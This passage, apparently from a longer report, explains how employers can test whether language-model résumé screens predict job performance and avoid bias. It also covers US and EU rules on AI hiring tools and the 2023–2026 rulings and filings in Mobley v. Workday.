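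Karvonen and Marks located the patterns in general models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were reading each résumé. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1, even with realistic context, and largely preserved the models' general performance. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that sends résumés to a closed commercial model can't apply it. It also targets only the model's response to race and gender, so a rule that rejects everyone with a career gap would still pass 36% of the men and 28% of the women.

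## How can an employer show that its screen works, and what does the law require?

Closing the gap between groups' scores doesn't make the scores predict job performance. To find out whether they do, an employer has to compare them with how people later perform, which takes months and more new hires than many employers have. US federal law has required such evidence mainly when a screen has an adverse impact, and most newer rules on AI in hiring don't require it.

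### A validation study, step by step

Suppose a company hires about 250 call-centre agents a year and wants to know whether a language model's résumé scores predict who will do the job well.

The company starts by analysing the job. Someone watches agents at work, interviews their supervisors, and lists the main tasks and the skills they require. The company uses this list to decide what to prompt the model to look for and what to count as good performance. It should also choose its main measure of performance now, such as a supervisor's rating after six months. If it waits for the results and then tries five independent outcomes, a worthless screen has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of correlating significantly with at least one of them at the 5% level.

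Next, the company commits to one model version, prompt, randomness setting, number of runs to average, and program for extracting text from applicants' files. Changing any of these can change the scores. For example, GPT's rating of one résumé rose by 26 points after researchers described the employer in the prompt.

The company then scores every applicant, hides the scores from the people making hiring decisions, and hires as it did before. If it hired only from the top half of the model's scores, the standard deviation of scores among its hires would shrink to about 60% of the applicants', and a correlation of 0.20 in the whole pool would be about 0.12 among the hires. The company also has to keep the scores from supervisors, because a supervisor who knows that a new agent scored 92 may let that influence her rating.

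Some agents will leave before their first rating. If a fifth do, the company has to hire 243 people to get 194 ratings. It should keep the scores of those who leave, since early departure is also worth predicting.

The number of people needed depends on the correlation, r, that the company expects among those it studies:

people needed = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation (80% power).

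| Correlation among the people studied | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.12 | 543 |
| 0.10 | 783 |

Hiring from the top half of the scores therefore nearly triples the sample the company needs, from about 194 to about 540. Detecting a correlation takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. With 194 people and an observed correlation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so the company would know that the scores have some predictive value but not whether they predict better than its existing method. With 50 people, it would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.20 about 70% of the time.

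The company can calculate impact ratios from all its applicants, so it will usually have enough data for the larger groups. Differential prediction is harder to check. If 30 of the 194 agents are Black, the correlation among them has a margin of error of about 0.35, so the company could detect only a very large difference between groups.

The last step is to repeat the analysis on new people, which matters most if the company tried several prompts and kept the best one. If it tested 20 prompts with unrelated scores on 194 agents and none had any validity, the best would still show a correlation of about 0.13 on average. Scores from real prompts are correlated with each other, so the effect would be smaller, but the company can find out how much of the best prompt's advantage was luck only by testing it on new people.

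An employer that has kept old applications can avoid most of the wait by having a prompted model score the applications of people hired three years ago, whose ratings it already has. This study has two weaknesses. It is still subject to range restriction, because recruiters read those résumés when they decided whom to hire, and the applications are three years old.

### Employers that hire too few people

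A firm that hires one customer service manager every two years can't gather a sample of 194 hires, but it can rely on content validation instead. For example, it could ask every applicant to answer three real complaints and have the model rate each reply against written standards.

Content validation requires knowing what the model scores. Campion notes that even opaque machine-learning methods produce descriptions of the features they scored, which an employer can compare with the job. A prompted model instead produces a written explanation, which may not give the real reason for the score. The employer should therefore test the model on replies with known faults. A rubric that lists the right skills is of little use if the model overlooks three-quarters of the cases where a skill is missing, as MiniMax-M3 did. Content validation also suits tasks better than traits. An employer can show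 that answering complaints is part of the job, but a score for "leadership" inferred from a résumé is too far from any observable task to validate this way.

Small employers can instead pool their data if they use the same screen for similar jobs. Ten firms with 20 hires each would have 200 people to study. Supervisors at one firm may rate more generously than those at another, so the researchers should compare people within each firm before combining the results. A vendor could organise this, but it would have an interest in the outcome, so it should commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds.

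The remaining option is to rely on evidence from a study done elsewhere. This works well for structured interviews, which researchers have studied in many jobs, although a firm that runs them badly won't get the average validity those studies found. It works poorly for résumé scores from a prompted model, because no one has published a correlation between those scores and job performance. A small employer can therefore make a better case for a short structured interview than for the most advanced résumé screen on the market.

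### Why the evidence expires

A validity coefficient describes one version of a screen, used on one pool of applicants for one job. A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas a paper test stays the same until its publisher revises it.

An employer can keep a few hundred old applications, score them again with each new version of the model, and compare the two sets of scores. Only very close agreement rules out a large change in validity. Suppose the old scores had a validity of 0.30 and the new scores correlate with them at 0.95. If the differences are random, validity falls only to 0.285. If they aren't, it could in principle be anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.99, the range narrows to between 0.16 and 0.43. The extremes are unlikely, but an employer should plan a new study if the correlation falls below 0.95.

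Jobs also change. If a call centre gives its routine calls to a chatbot, its agents are left with the angriest customers, and a screen that predicted speed on simple calls may predict little about how well applicants will do the new work.

#### What applications still reveal

The largest recent change is that applicants now write with help from language models. This help lowers a screen's validity when it benefits some applicants more than others for reasons unrelated to ability, or when it erases differences that used to reveal ability. For example, if unequal help adds random variance equal to half the original variance in scores, a validity of 0.24 falls to 0.20 (0.24 ÷ √1.5).

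Freelancing platforms provide the best evidence that this is happening, because they recorded applications before and after AI tools arrived. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a platform that introduced a tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access wrote letters that matched the job posts more closely, and they got more callbacks. But the correlation between how closely a letter matched the post and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to past work. *Making Talk Cheap* simulated a market without informative letters, in which employers hired the most able workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

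Résumés may remain more informative than cover letters, because they contain dates, employers and qualifications that someone can check. The 2026 evidence is mixed. Two of the models that Koizumi and colleagues tested gave tailored résumés nearly uniform ratings, but in Pagan and colleagues' experiment the choice of writing model mattered little once the evaluating models were given the CV. Neither study measured later job performance.

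Help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton studied nearly half a million jobseekers and gave a random subset software that corrected the language in their résumés. Employers hired those jobseekers 8% more often and were no less satisfied with them afterward. Correcting spelling may make real skills easier to see, whereas a tool that writes the whole text can also give a false impression of the interest and effort that a letter used to demonstrate.

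Applicants misrepresented themselves long before language models. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people who weren't applying for a job. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) reported that more than 90% of undergraduate job candidates faked to some degree, though fewer came close to lying. Selection methods kept some validity despite this, partly because researchers estimated it from real applicants who were already faking. Employers likewise need to measure a screen's validity for AI-written applications on current applicants, rather than rely on a study of résumés from 2021.

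### What the Guidelines and the profession ask for

Campion treats two documents as the foundations of professional practice in the United States. One is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The other is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP).

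The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. According to Mondaq, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must conduct a formal validation study to show that the procedure is job related. The study can use a correlation with performance, the content of the job, or evidence that the procedure measures a trait the job requires. A correlation normally has to be significant at the 5% level, but no minimum size applies to every job. The employer must also look for alternatives that are about as valid and have less adverse impact.

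Several details of the Guidelines apply well to language models. An employer can't substitute a vendor's reputation or testimonials for evidence. It may use another employer's study if a job analysis shows that the main work is substantially the same. The Guidelines also warn against picking the best of many predictors or criteria without a safeguard against chance, and picking the best of 20 prompts carries the same risk. They set no expiry date for a study, but changes in the job and the labour market affect whether it is still current.

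The Guidelines don't require an employer to validate a screen that has no adverse impact, even if the screen is useless. SIOP's *Principles* apply to any selection procedure but have no legal force. They call for an analysis of the work, sound evidence for each intended use of the scores, and documentation that another expert could check. They also accept evidence from meta-analyses more readily than the Guidelines do, which predate most of that research. In 2023 SIOP issued recommendations for AI-based assessments, including that their scores should be consistent and predict job performance or another relevant outcome.

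### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In US law, "disparate impact" liability is based on unequal results rather than intent. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to eliminate its use as far as possible. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination. According to Mondaq, the department also argued that the guidelines' validation requirements "radically deviate" from the statute, and it would presume common selection procedures lawful.

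Former officials disagree with the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They say the Supreme Court has enforced both the ban on intentional discrimination and the rule on unequal results for decades without finding a constitutional conflict. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The Justice Department's worry that employers will feel pressure to adjust their hiring by race is more convincing for small employers than for large ones. A company with a good validation study can defend a screen that has an adverse impact, so it doesn't need to make such adjustments. A company that could never gather 194 ratings has a weaker defence and might be tempted to make them. But presuming that selection procedures are job related would remove most of the incentive to check whether they are.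 Even years of experience, which has a validity of 0.07, would probably be presumed job related.

Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Congress wrote this form of liability into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it.

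Two federal agencies are moving away from the Guidelines. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, and the change has little effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. Ogletree, an employment law firm, reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but had issued no final rule by the summer. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

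Even before the executive order, the EEOC had not brought a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The legal risk now comes mainly from private plaintiffs and the states.

### Audits, notices and paperwork

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law written for automated hiring tools. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, doesn't cover age or disability, and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

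Workday sells recruiting software with a feature called Spotlight, which grades applicants from A to D on how well their qualifications match a job. In *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, Workday reports that an outside firm, Secretariat, analysed six months of applications to Workday for jobs in the New York area and found no evidence of disparate impact. The analysis covered only the five job profiles with the most applications, and left out people who hadn't reported their gender or race. Workday warns that results may differ for other employers. The analysis also can't show whether applicants with an A did better work than those with a C.

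Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer can argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters keep enough discretion. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

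State rules vary on whether unequal results are enough for liability.

| Rule | Date | Main requirement for hiring | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Annual audit of impact ratios, notice to candidates | None |
| California regulations | October 2025 | Existing discrimination law covers automated decisions; keep records for four years | Can support a defence |
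| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; notice to candidates | No separate duty |
| Texas, HB 149 | January 2026 | No AI use intended to discriminate; unequal results alone don't prove intent | None |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | December 2027 | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, stated accuracy | Accuracy, but no set criterion |

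An employer that recruits in both Texas and Illinois can therefore get opposite legal results from the same impact ratio. California gives employers the strongest reason to test for bias, because how well and how recently they tested can count for or against them in a dispute.

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The supplier must manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation, and state how accurate it is. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs, and tell candidates about it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace since February 2025, with narrow exceptions.

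The Act goes further than Local Law 144 because it covers accuracy as well as bias. But it doesn't define accuracy as a correlation with job performance, so a supplier might instead report how often its scores match recruiters' decisions. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screen gives it a high-risk purpose, and may therefore take on the supplier's duties as well as its own.

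### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

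No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far decide which claims may continue, mostly on the assumption that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The first important ruling came in July 2024. The *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024) quotes the allegation, taken from Workday's website, that its software can automatically advance or reject candidates. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates such decisions to it, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

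The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The standard at this stage is low, "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend candidates. Judge Lin answered that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants' fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". HR Dive reported that a later order extended the group to people whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored or ranked.

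#### The 2026 rulings

In an order of 14 January, Lin (2026) questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to invest enough in the case. She also cancelled the deadline for seeking a class action, with a new one to be set later.

On 6 March Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. She dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to correct them. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the ruling was much less dramatic than the coverage suggested, since courts had allowed such age claims for years. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling on age claims immediately.

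On 22 June, Lin allowed the corrected claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the California claims can continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. This could let applicants outside California use the state's law against a vendor based there. The revived disability claim alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim over Workday's own hiring because she hadn't given permission to add them.

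A 29 May ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler matters more for validation. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, which it had no legal right to demand from them, but it did have to produce its own workforce demographic reports.

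For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. An employer can learn about a problem from confidential tests, but to prove that its screen is job related, it will have to show someone the evidence.

#### The filings of autumn 2026

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the proposed classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability and could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, so that each person would have to sue separately.

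Workday argues that the three challenged features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work differently for each customer. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the case. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

These objections are serious if accurate, since the plaintiffs must eventually show a significant disparity and link it to a specific practice. Workday makes a weaker argument when it says that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their experiences would look alike even if the features had lowered many applicants' chances. A proper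 comparison needs the results of all applicants at both kinds of employer, and the employers hold most of those results.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 to decide whether the applicants can proceed as a group. Whether Workday's scores predict job performance may not come up until much later. If the plaintiffs prove a racial disparity under Title VII, the defence will have to show that the screening is job related. Federal law sets a lower bar for the age claim, where the defence need only show a reasonable factor other than age.
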